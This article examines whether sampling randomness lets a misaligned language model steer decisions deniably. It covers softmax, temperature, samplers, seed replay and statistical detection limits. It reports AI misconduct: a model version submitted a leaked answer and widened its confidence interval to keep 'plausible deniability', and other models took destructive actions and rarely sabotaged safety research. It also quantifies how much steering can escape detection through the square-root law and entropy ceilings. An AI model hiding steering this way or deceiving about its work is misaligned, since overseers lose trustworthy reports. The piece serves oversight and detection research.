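# Sampling randomness as cover for steering by a misaligned language model

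## How a language model draws its next word

Large language models write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece comes partly from a random draw, so chance could always explain a single odd or slanted answer. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could therefore have room to steer outcomes without any single output revealing it. How much room it has, if any, depends on what is random and which part of the system supplies the randomness.

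### From prompt to probabilities

A token is a word or part of a word. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that English tokens average between 3.6 and 4.8 characters, depending on the model and the kind of writing. A model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can produce, typically contains tens of thousands. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, then computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model outputs a distribution over the whole vocabulary, and picking one token from it is a separate problem.

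The model first computes a logit for each token, a raw score that is later converted into a probability. The network condenses the context into a list of a few thousand numbers and stores a list of the same length for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which is large when the lists are closely aligned. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. Only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

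A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which divides every logit before exponentiation. Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits, so a low temperature magnifies gaps and a high one shrinks them. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains that the name comes from statistical physics, where a cold system stays near its lowest-energy state and a hot one spreads out over many states.

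Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that opens with "The weather today was cold and". It could sensibly continue with "overcast" or "grey" but hardly with "sugary", and a random number determines which of the two good candidates appears. Suppose the vocabulary held only those three words, with invented logits of 2.0 for "overcast", 1.8 for "grey" and 0 for "sugary".

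| Word | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| grey | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| sugary | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00003 |
| *Entropy* | | *1.29 bits* | *0.84 bits* |

The bottom row gives the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a draw is:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. At temperature 1, the three-word draw has somewhat more entropy than a coin toss.

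Lowering the temperature to 0.2 nearly eliminates "sugary", because its gap below the top word grows from 2 to 10, making the top word about 22,000 times as likely. The gap between "overcast" and "grey" grows only from 0.2 to 1, so "grey" still comes up more than a quarter of the time. Two tokens with equal logits stay equally likely at any temperature above zero. Engines treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time ("greedy decoding"), and it is the only temperature that removes the random draw.

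Real output follows the same pattern. The University of New Mexico page shows three answers from a model at each of several temperatures, all to a request for one unconventional cat name. At 0.2, all three were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", though the surname and the opening words still varied. At 1.4, the answers included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax".

Temperature never reduces a probability to exactly zero, and the small probabilities of implausible tokens add up across a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical total for these tokens. At that rate, sampling 500 tokens from the unfiltered distribution would be practically certain to produce at least one implausible token, and the model would build on it. Most systems therefore filter the distribution before they draw. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, credit the two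 usual filters, top-k and top-p, to Fan and colleagues (2018) and Holtzman and colleagues (2020) respectively. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Because k stays fixed while the context changes, a k of 50 keeps 49 implausible words after "The capital of France is" but may discard plausible ones after "The story begins with". Top-p instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the set grows and shrinks with the model's uncertainty. In the example at temperature 1, a threshold of 0.9 keeps "overcast" and "grey", which together hold 0.93, and rescales them to 0.55 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.95 keeps all three tokens.

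The usual order is temperature, then top-k, then top-p, but Aboulalaâ notes that this is only a convention and that the order affects the result. With a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p threshold of 0.7, applying the temperature first raises "overcast" to 0.73, which passes the threshold alone, so no other word can be drawn. If top-p comes first, "overcast" has only 0.51, so "grey" is kept too and the draw is still random. The threshold also differs between systems. Aboulalaâ gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the normal range, whereas Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical for its Claude models, which keeps far more of the unlikely words.

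### From probabilities to a token

Everything up to this point is deterministic arithmetic. Chance enters with the sampler, the ordinary code outside the model that picks one token from the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the piece the dart hits is the next token. The lengths of the pieces contain all the knowledge of language, since the dart is "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language".

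To draw a token, the sampler uses a pseudorandom number, which a formula produces from a starting number called the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the sampler combines the seed with the token's position in the text and scrambles the result. Each position gets a fresh number, and anyone with the seed can recompute them all. Inference engines then turn these numbers into tokens in one of two common ways.

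The inverse probability transform adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, draws one number between 0 and 1, and returns the first token at which the running total passes that number. In the example at temperature 1, the running totals are 0.512 after "overcast", 0.931 after "grey" and 1 after "sugary". If the seed yields 0.60 at this position, the token is "grey", and repeating the run with the same seed and logits gives "grey" every time. At temperature 0.2, the running total after "overcast" rises to 0.731, which is above 0.60, so the same draw gives "overcast".

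The Gumbel-max trick instead draws a separate random number U between 0 and 1 for each token, converts it to noise by the formula g = −ln(−ln U), adds T × g to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the seed yields 0.40, 0.67 and 0.19 for the three words, the noise values are 0.09, 0.92 and −0.51. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.09, 2.72 and −0.51, so the sampler picks "grey". At temperature 0.2 the noise counts for a fifth as much, the totals are 2.02, 1.98 and −0.10, and the sampler picks "overcast".

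Taking the maximum over noisy scores reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Aboulalaâ proves this with a short integral, but a race between alarms shows it more directly. The quantity −ln U behaves like the waiting time of an alarm that rings at random, after one unit of time on average. If each token has its own alarm, sped up by a factor of exp(z / T), the token with the highest noisy score is the one whose alarm rings first. The chance that a token's alarm rings first is its speed divided by the total speed of all the alarms, which is the softmax formula.

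Gumbel-max and the inverse transform sample from the same distribution, and the choice between them depends mostly on hardware. Gumbel-max needs only one pass over the vocabulary, which a graphics processor can do in parallel, with no sorting or running totals. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that most modern engines, including the widely used vLLM, use it for that reason. Rinberg and colleagues list Ollama and Hugging Face's library among those that use the inverse transform. The two methods can return different tokens for the same seed, so repeating a draw requires knowing which one the server ran, as well as the temperature and filter settings.

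With all of that fixed, the draw is deterministic. The seed and the logits determine the first token, which joins the context and helps determine the next logits, and so on to the end of the response, so the response is random only to someone who does not know the seed. In practice, numerical noise (tiny differences in the logits from rounding and hardware) can occasionally change which token is chosen in a close case.

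A language model has billions of parameters or more, while Karvonen and colleagues estimate that the core sampling logic is a few dozen lines of code. A sampling fault can still spoil a good model's output. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code for Claude models running on Google's TPU chips, which exposed a fault in a routine that quickly finds the highest-scoring tokens. As a result, the sampler sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic traced that month's complaints about quality to this and two other infrastructure bugs. Each had a specific cause, but their combined effect looked to the investigating engineers like "random, inconsistent degradation".

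That was an accident, but the same separation between model and sampler matters for steering. Whoever controls the sampler or the seed can change which token comes out without changing the model's probabilities. A misaligned model that controls neither can only use its logits to make a token more or less likely, and cannot choose which token is drawn. Rinberg and colleagues considered the first case, with an attacker in control of the server, and Karvonen and colleagues were concerned with providers that run something other than what they advertise. Results about a tampered server do not necessarily apply to a misaligned model.

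### Policy entropy

In reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outcomes, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Researchers who train language models this way call the model a policy. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Appending that token produces the next situation. For a model working as an agent, one can also treat a whole message or command as a single action made up of many tokens.

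Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of these choices, measured here in bits. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the entropy of each next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a response and then over many responses and prompts. *AEM* (2026), which studies agents that act over several turns, uses the same name for a sum over the turns. Many papers, including *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), use natural logarithms, and dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.

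The entropy of a complete response equals the expected sum of the entropies at its positions, a result known as the chain rule. Ten draws like the one in the three-word example would have a total entropy of 12.9 bits if each had the same probabilities regardless of the earlier draws. A typical outcome of those ten draws has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. Even the most likely outcome, "overcast" all ten times, occurs only about once in 800 tries. Aboulalaâ uses this argument to explain why sampling almost never produces the most probable text. Nearly every honest response of any length is very improbable as an exact string of tokens, so improbability alone is not evidence of steering.

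*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts average entropy into a more intuitive "branching factor", the effective number of equally likely options per token, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. The three-word draw has a branching factor of 2.4 at temperature 1 and 1.8 at temperature 0.2. In its creative story-writing tests, one family of openly released models had a factor of 4.05 (2.0 bits per token) for the base model, which had only learned to continue text, 2.35 (1.2 bits) after fine-tuning on example answers, and 2.17 (1.1 bits) after further training on preferences between answers. Six other models, answering multiple-choice science and mathematics questions with written-out reasoning, had factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Part of that difference arises because the stories were sampled at temperature 1 and the answers at 0.6,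 but other work has found a difference in the same direction.

*WaterMod* (2025) reports lower token entropy for grade-school arithmetic problems and short Python programs than for continuing a news article, and attributes the difference to the determinism of symbolic calculation and the rigid syntax of code. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured entropy while models wrote low-level code for graphics processors. For one operation, the mean ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 per token across six programming formats, which is under 0.2 bits whether the figures are in bits or nats. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the temperature at which a model would best account for existing text. It finds about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code, though it tested only English text and small and medium-sized models.

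This pattern arises because some contexts allow more continuations than others. A story can continue in many ways, but after "2 + 2 =", Anthropic's example, only one token is right if the model is completing a sum. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that low entropy shows only that the continuation is predictable to the model, so the answer can still be wrong.

A response with a low average can still leave some tokens open. An average of 0.1 bits could come from a response in which one token in ten is an even choice between two options and the other nine are fixed. A programmer can word code comments freely, and factual prose can put the same facts in a different order. In the New Mexico study, a model explained the origin of the name "Kannon", a Buddhist figure, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. The core etymology was accurate throughout that range, while the arrangement and emphasis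 varied.

Training and context also change the figure. Yang and colleagues found that alignment tuning, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, cuts the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy. The two groups seem to disagree about how entropy per token changes over a long response. Cao and colleagues found that it rises in base models, while Yang and colleagues usually saw it fall in both base and tuned models. Their sampler settings probably explain much of this difference. Yang and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.9, which removes many of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues suspect of throwing a base model off course.

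Entropy rises again after an unexpected event. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and then one message of feedback from the environment. The branching factor at the next step was higher when the message reported an event that spoiled part of the plan than when it reported expected progress, although the effect was smaller in the more heavily tuned models. An agent's choices may therefore vary most just after something has gone wrong.

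## Where steering could happen and what makes it deniable

Suppose the buyers at a manufacturing firm ask an AI assistant which of two suppliers, Alder or Birch, should get each order. Both offer the same part at the same price and delivery time. The developers have no preference, so the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities an honest system would use, is 50/50. After some months, the buyers notice that Alder has received 60% of the recommendations.

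The surplus could come from the model's own probabilities or from a sampler that ignores them. The assistant could also do something too rare to noticeably change that percentage, such as inventing a safety recall to discredit Birch in about one answer in a thousand. An investigator with complete logs could tell these cases apart, partly by replay, which means recomputing a logged output on a trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed.

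| Case | Probability the model gave Alder | Share of answers naming Alder | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 0.50 | about 50% | same answers |
| Tilted model | 0.60 | about 60% | same answers |
| Dishonest sampler | 0.50 | about 60% | different supplier in at least 10% of answers |
| Rare harmful act | about 0.50 | about 50% | same answers, including the invented recalls |

The table leaves out numerical noise and assumes that the server could not choose its own seeds.

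### A tilt in the model's probabilities

At temperature 1, a model can produce the 60% by giving Alder's logit a lead of only 0.41. It needs no access to the server, the sampler or the seed, because the logits are its own output. But it can only shift the probabilities, not choose which buyers get which answer. Four buyers in ten still get "Birch", and the random draw determines which four.

An investigator who can read the probabilities sees the 0.60 on the first run. Deciding whether 0.60 is suspicious is harder, because models with no known agenda show much stronger preferences. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lists of five interchangeable online services, for tasks such as fetching a weather forecast, and counted which service each model chose. They measured bias as the total variation distance from equal shares, which is the fraction of choices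 that would have to change to make the split even. Alder's 60% gives a distance of 0.10, while the seven models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, although five options leave more room for imbalance than two. On the same scale, the models' preference for particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so an honest model might favour Alder because the prompt names it first.

A familiar brand name can determine which product a model recommends. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, presented three models with ten skincare products that had identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones, and no model recommended an invented brand.

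Some leans happen to favour the model's maker. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

A lean like this need not involve a goal or anyone's decision. Parikh also examined three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The preference for commonly recommended brands over better-known ones rose by 11 to 24 percentage points at the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better. Parikh measured this directly from the models' probabilities, without sampling any answers. The training data for that stage hardly mentioned the brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one model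 family, the better answer named the recommended brand three times.

Someone with influence over the training data could also create a lean on purpose. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text full of one service's description, the model went from choosing that service 0.6% of the time to 12.8%. A logged 0.60 therefore proves that the model leans towards Alder, but the lean could come from an accident of training, deliberate tampering or a misaligned goal.

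### A dishonest sampler or server

If the model assigns each supplier a probability of 0.50 and Alder still gets 60% of the answers, the skew was introduced after the model computed its probabilities. Whoever controls the server or the sampling code is responsible, such as an intruder, an insider or the provider itself. A misaligned model could be responsible only if it had taken control of the machine that runs it, which would itself be a serious security breach.

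Honest draws would give Alder about half of the answers, so the server must change at least one answer in ten from Birch to Alder to reach 60%. Each change leaves a token mismatch, a position where the served token differs from the replayed one. The investigator, who has the seed, can therefore catch an individual dishonest pick that would look like a fair coin toss to anyone without it.

Rinberg and colleagues define inference verification as confirming that a specific model, correctly run, produced a given text. They note that their verification method flags bugs as well as attacks, so a mismatch shows that something went wrong on the server but not why. In August 2025, for example, a fault unrelated to steering made some Claude models drop their most probable token.

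Rinberg and colleagues designed their method to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, inside its ordinary answers. They note in a footnote that the method protects against a malicious server but offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's own "intended behavior".

The same limit applies to the suppliers. Replay tests only whether the output was drawn from the model's probabilities without tampering, not whether those probabilities serve what the developers wanted. If the model itself leans towards Alder, a server that hasn't been tampered with will reproduce that lean and pass every check.

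### A harmful act with a small probability

Unlike a recommendation of Alder, the invented recall can't be defended, because a buyer who looks it up will find that no recall took place. Only the cause remains deniable, since the false claim could be a one-off error or a sign that the model is disposed to sabotage Birch.

If there is any steering here, the model does it. When tokens are sampled, even a well-meaning model has some chance of producing a harmful answer. To cause harm, a model only needs to give such an answer a small probability in a situation where it does damage, and to be used enough for the answer to come up. For example, an assistant that invents a recall in one of every 1,000 answers would invent about two a day if it answered 2,000 questions a day.

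Replaying the run with the original seed reproduces the recall and shows that the sampler worked correctly. A fresh run from the same point will usually produce something else, which makes the event look like a fluke. Anthropic reported this pattern in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Its researchers collected internal coding sessions in which either this model or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They restarted each session from just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next action. The models acted destructively less than half of the time. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the sessions for their bad outcomes. The destructive acts were overeager attempts to finish a task, not steering, but anyone investigating the recall would face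 the same difficulty.

Testing beforehand may miss such acts. In a simulated workplace, the final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a set of 100 test runs would include no destructive actions about three times in four. Outside testers found that an early version never sabotaged AI safety research unless they placed it in a session where sabotage was already under way. They cautioned that a model might still start such sabotage "extremely rarely" without their tests detecting it.

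### What makes an output deniable

An output is deniable if honest random sampling could plausibly have produced it, regardless of motive. A steered recommendation of Alder and an honest one are equally deniable, since each has a probability of 0.5 under the reference distribution. Deniability depends on the probability of the supplier choice rather than of the exact wording, which is improbable in almost any honest answer.

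A long record of answers can be strong evidence of steering even if each answer is deniable on its own. If 600 of 1,000 recommendations name Alder, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because an honest 50/50 system would reach that count less than once in a billion attempts. But only the firm or the provider can count all the answers, and a buyer who has asked the assistant once has seen a single unremarkable one.

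More detailed evidence can have the same effect on a single output. Given the seed, an honest system could have returned only one answer, apart from rare cases of numerical noise. A different answer, which would have had a 50% chance if the seed were unknown, is therefore nearly impossible under honest sampling. The seed doesn't help detect a model that has shifted the probabilities themselves, but the logged probability of 0.60 does, provided that 50/50 was the right baseline.

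That proviso is the weak point of the exercise. Suppose Alder's catalogue entry matches the buyers' wording more closely. Blankenstein and colleagues found that this kind of match predicted a model's choice better than any other feature they measured, although it left most of the variation unexplained. An honest model might then name Alder 60% of the time, so we would expect it to produce the same record of 600 in 1,000.

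A developer can get a more reliable baseline by taking the final choice away from the model. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the services that could do the job, then had ordinary code pick one at random with equal probability. Their overall measure of bias, which averages the preference for services and the preference for list positions, fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Because the odds of the random pick are known, an investigator can check the actual picks against them. The small model could still introduce bias when it draws up the list, and it left out about 11% of the suitable services.

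### Is randomness good cover?

The argument for good cover is that when policy entropy is high, many different outputs are unremarkable, so one chosen for a hidden reason should be hard to pick out. Nobody can fault the assistant for naming Alder today or for naming it again tomorrow, and chance can always explain the choice.

A model's answers can still have low entropy when many answers are acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, had each of six models choose between two opposing positions on 220 contested questions with no correct answer, six times per question. The six choices split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 cases, whereas fair coin tosses would have done so in about 410. If the assistant treated suppliers this way, it would name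 the same one almost every time, and there would be little randomness to hide steering.

Models may also lack the control that careful steering requires. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the 70/30 split correctly. In all three model families they compared, the version trained to follow instructions strayed further from the requested odds than the base model. A model with this weakness that tried to name Alder 60% of the time might well name it every time. But GPT-4o is an old model, and *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that leading models can act at specified low rates, mostly when they reason visibly.

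A cruder skill would be making a choice more or less random on request. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (2026) tested a range of open-source models on choices between two options with no correct answer, instructing the models to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models moved in the requested direction, and did so better when the instructions were more explicit.

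The researchers then compared the models' internal activity under the two kinds of instruction. They found a direction, meaning a consistent pattern of change in the numbers inside the model, that accompanied the shift in entropy. When they adjusted the activity along this direction, the entropy changed even with no instruction in the prompt, so the pattern is a cause of the shift and not just a by-product.

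The study shows that some models can adjust how random their choices are when told to, but not whether any model would do so unprompted to hide something. In the supplier example, using this skill to raise the entropy would also weaken the steering, because it would move the two-way choice back towards 50/50. Stronger steering leaves less randomness to hide behind, since the entropy falls from 0.97 bits at 60/40 to 0.47 at 90/10. Entropy alone is a poor way to detect steering because a mild tilt barely changes it.

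One argument that randomness is weak cover is that an ordinary model does not control the draw. To steer a particular order to Alder, it has to raise Alder's probability for that order, perhaps close to 1, and the log for that answer will record that probability. This argument seems right for a model that has not broken into its own server.

They can also argue that a tilt always shows in the probabilities. This argument works better for a one-word answer than for a page of advice, where the lean may lie in which facts the model mentions and how it words them. Pradhan and colleagues had users raise a contested question as a hypothetical and mention which way they leaned. When the user's position conflicted with the side the model had chosen earlier, the model criticised it one-sidedly in 46% of replies, compared with 16% when the two matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did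 not mention having a view of its own. A lean like this is spread over many tokens, and the researchers found it by scoring thousands of replies. Auditors checking the probabilities would need some comparable way to add up many small differences, over prompts that happen to bring the lean out.

The last argument on this side is that a model can be biased without randomness. At temperature 0, it recommends Alder every time if Alder's logit is even slightly higher than Birch's. Blankenstein and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 2 reduced GPT-3.5's bias only from about 0.35 to about 0.29. At temperature 0, nobody could attribute a recommendation to chance, but each one would still be defensible because Alder is as good as Birch.

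This last point seems the most important. Randomness allows the excuse that the draw happened to favour Alder, but a long record, a seed or a logged probability can refute that. Most of the cover in this example comes from the other excuse, that Alder was a perfectly good choice. That excuse comes from the task and would still be available without any random draws.

### Is there a documented case?

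Neither the research above nor Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour records a real case of a model using sampling noise as cover for steering. These sources are far from a complete survey of AI incidents, and a successful case would look like chance.

The closest case involves uncertainty in an estimate rather than randomness in sampling. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it accidentally ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval, the range it gave for the true value, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its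 description of this moment included the phrase "maintaining plausible deniability".

The model passed off a leaked answer as an honest estimate. It did not blame a random draw, and its written reasoning revealed the plan. Anthropic describes such cover-ups as rare and has not seen this behaviour in the final version. According to Transformer's 2026 news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company is "fairly confident" that incidents like this were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue an unrelated hidden goal.

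## How much steering a given amount of randomness can hide

A single recommendation of Alder is weak evidence of steering, but 600 out of 1,000 practically rule out a fair draw. An investigator can calculate how many answers it takes to distinguish a tilt of a given size from chance. That number also limits how many orders a system can move before the steering becomes detectable. In the easiest case to calculate, an honest assistant names each supplier with probability 0.5, independently for every order, and the investigator sees only the names.

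### Telling a tilted choice from a fair one

Suppose an honest assistant would name Alder 50% of the time and a steered one 55% of the time. An investigator trying to tell which one they have could accuse an honest assistant or miss a steered one. If they see only one answer, the best rule is to suspect the assistant if it names Alder. This rule accuses an honest assistant 50% of the time and misses a steered one 45% of the time. The two error rates add up to 95%, compared with 100% for guessing without looking at the answer.

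Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, a paper on hiding radio signals in background noise, use a standard theorem about this sum. For the best possible test, it equals one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.05 for a single order. Total variation is awkward to compute for long records, so they switch to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

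D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ q(i) ln( q(i) / p(i) )

Here p(i) is the honest probability of outcome i and q(i) is the tilted one. The ratio q(i)/p(i) measures how strongly an outcome favours the tilted hypothesis. "Alder" is 1.1 times as likely to come from the tilted assistant as from the honest one, and "Birch" is 0.9 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios, +0.095 and −0.105, are scores that the investigator can add up over a whole record. The divergence is the average score per answer if the assistant is tilted, or 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105 = 0.005. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and for n independent answers it is n times as large.

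For a small tilt δ away from 50/50, the divergence is close to 2δ². Halving the tilt roughly halves the evidence each answer carries, since "Alder" is now only 1.05 times as likely as under honest sampling. It also halves the margin by which answers that point towards steering outnumber those that point away from it, so the divergence falls by a factor of four. Reaching a given level of confidence takes a fixed total of evidence, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/δ².

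The investigator can do the same sum with plain counts. Over 1,300 orders, an honest assistant names Alder 650 times on average, with a standard deviation of 18. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the investigator raises the alarm only at 692 or more, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. An assistant with a 55% tilt averages 715. That is about 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, so the test catches it 90% of the time (statisticians call this 90% power). For any small tilt, the number of choices needed is

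n ≈ (2.33 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 3.25 / δ²

| Alder's probability | Divergence per choice | Choices needed to detect it | Orders moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 320 | 32 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 1,300 | 65 |
| 51% | 0.00020 | 32,500 | 325 |
| 50.1% | 0.0000020 | 3,250,000 | 3,250 |

The orders moved are those an honest assistant would, on average, have given to Birch. The divergence times the number of choices is about 6.5 in every row, which is the total evidence needed for these two error rates. An investigator equally suspicious of a surplus for Birch needs slightly more data, about 1,490 orders in total in the 55% case.

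Researchers have measured leans in current models that are large enough to detect from far shorter records. With the same error rates, about 60 independent replies of each kind would be enough to detect the gap in one-sided criticism that Pradhan and colleagues measured (46% against 16%). The models also one-sidedly praised the side opposite the user's in 36% of replies when the user disagreed with them and in 4% when the user agreed. Detecting that gap would take about 40 replies of each kind.

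### The square-root law

A smaller tilt survives for longer and moves more orders in total. Going from 55% to 51% cuts the tilt by a factor of 5, but it takes 25 times as long to detect, so the number of orders moved by then is 5 times as large. If m is the number of orders moved, then m = nδ, and substituting this into the formula for n gives

m ≈ 1.8 √n

Over 10,000 orders, an assistant can move about 180 before the investigator has a 90% chance of catching it. Over a million orders, it can move about 1,800. The total grows tenfold, but the share of orders moved falls from 1.8% to 0.18%.

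A 90% chance of being caught is hardly hidden, so a steerer that wanted to be safe would have to do much less. Bash and colleagues use a result named Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to at most √(nD/2) for n independent choices. With D close to 2δ², this works out at m/√n, and the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β of any test must therefore satisfy

α + β ≥ 1 − m/√n

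If an assistant moved 100 orders in a million, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test would add up to at least about 0.9, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch it at most about 11% of the time. A fixed tilt eventually becomes detectable as the log grows, because the investigator can always test all of it. To stay hidden, the tilt has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the log.

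The law comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking material such as photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. Ker's simplest version of the theorem is close to the supplier example. Each of n independent random bits has the same fixed probability of being a 1, and a hidden message changes that probability for about m of them. For large enough n, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists if m grows faster than √n, while every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if m grows more slowly than √n. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested four detection methods on messages and cover material of various sizes, and the results closely matched the law.

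Bash and colleagues proved a counterpart for radio, where the sender must keep the signal weak enough for an eavesdropper to mistake it for static. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the eavesdropper's α + β above 1 − ε, for any chosen ε. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the eavesdropper will detect the signal or the receiver won't be able to decode the message reliably. The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the sender and receiver already share a secret, and that the sender knows a minimum level for the eavesdropper's noise. Later work extended the law to channels that carry only zeros and ones, according to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024).

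These theorems concern messages, so they involve a receiver and a shared secret. Pushing orders towards Alder requires neither, and the counting argument applies to it directly. Bash and colleagues trace the radio and steganography laws to the fact that relative entropy grows with the square of a small change. The 1/δ² above comes from the same fact.

The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in some models of steganography the hidden information grows in direct proportion to n. In these models the hiding leaves the distribution of the outputs unchanged, while Ker's theorem covers hiding that changes it.

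### Outputs that match the honest odds

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a test between two distributions, one of outputs with a hidden message and one of outputs without, and measures security by the relative entropy between them. If the relative entropy is zero, the two distributions are the same, and no test of the outputs can do better than guessing, however many outputs it examines.

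For photographs, escaping the square-root law is mostly theoretical. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that a sender must know a distribution to match it perfectly, and nobody knows the true distribution of digital images. With a language model, however, anyone who controls the server can read the exact distribution that the outputs are supposed to follow, so a tampered server could escape the law.

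Even so, a server that perfectly matches honest sampling can't name Alder more often than honest sampling does. If honest sampling names Alder half of the time, the server must too. The sequence of Alders and Birches could still carry a message to someone who holds a secret key, and the entropy of the outputs limits how much steering of this kind is possible.

This ceiling holds because a receiver has to recover the message from the text, so the message cannot contain more information than the text does. If the text also has to follow the reference distribution, the average information it contains equals the entropy of that distribution. A choice with only one possible outcome can therefore hide nothing, and a fair choice between two suppliers can hide at most one bit. The draw between "overcast", "grey" and "sugary" can hide at most 1.29 bits on average at temperature 1 and 0.84 bits at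 temperature 0.2.

The maximum steering a whole response can hide depends heavily on the task. Yang and colleagues measured 1.1 bits per token for stories by a fully tuned model, so a 500-token story could hide about 550 bits. The code for graphics processors had under 0.2 bits per token, so 500 tokens of it could hide fewer than 100 bits. Individual responses vary around these averages. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) defines the "empirical entropy" of a response as −log₂ of its probability, and describes it as the number of random bits that went into drawing the response.

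Rinberg and colleagues report that the best steganographic schemes for language models can almost reach the entropy ceiling. This result applies to an attacker who controls the server, and replay with the original seed would let such an attacker hide much less. Even the full ceiling is an obstacle to stealing model weights, because smuggling out a one-terabyte model at 550 bits per story would take about 15 billion stories. The ceiling offers much less protection against steering a decision, because one bit is enough to indicate which of two suppliers to choose.

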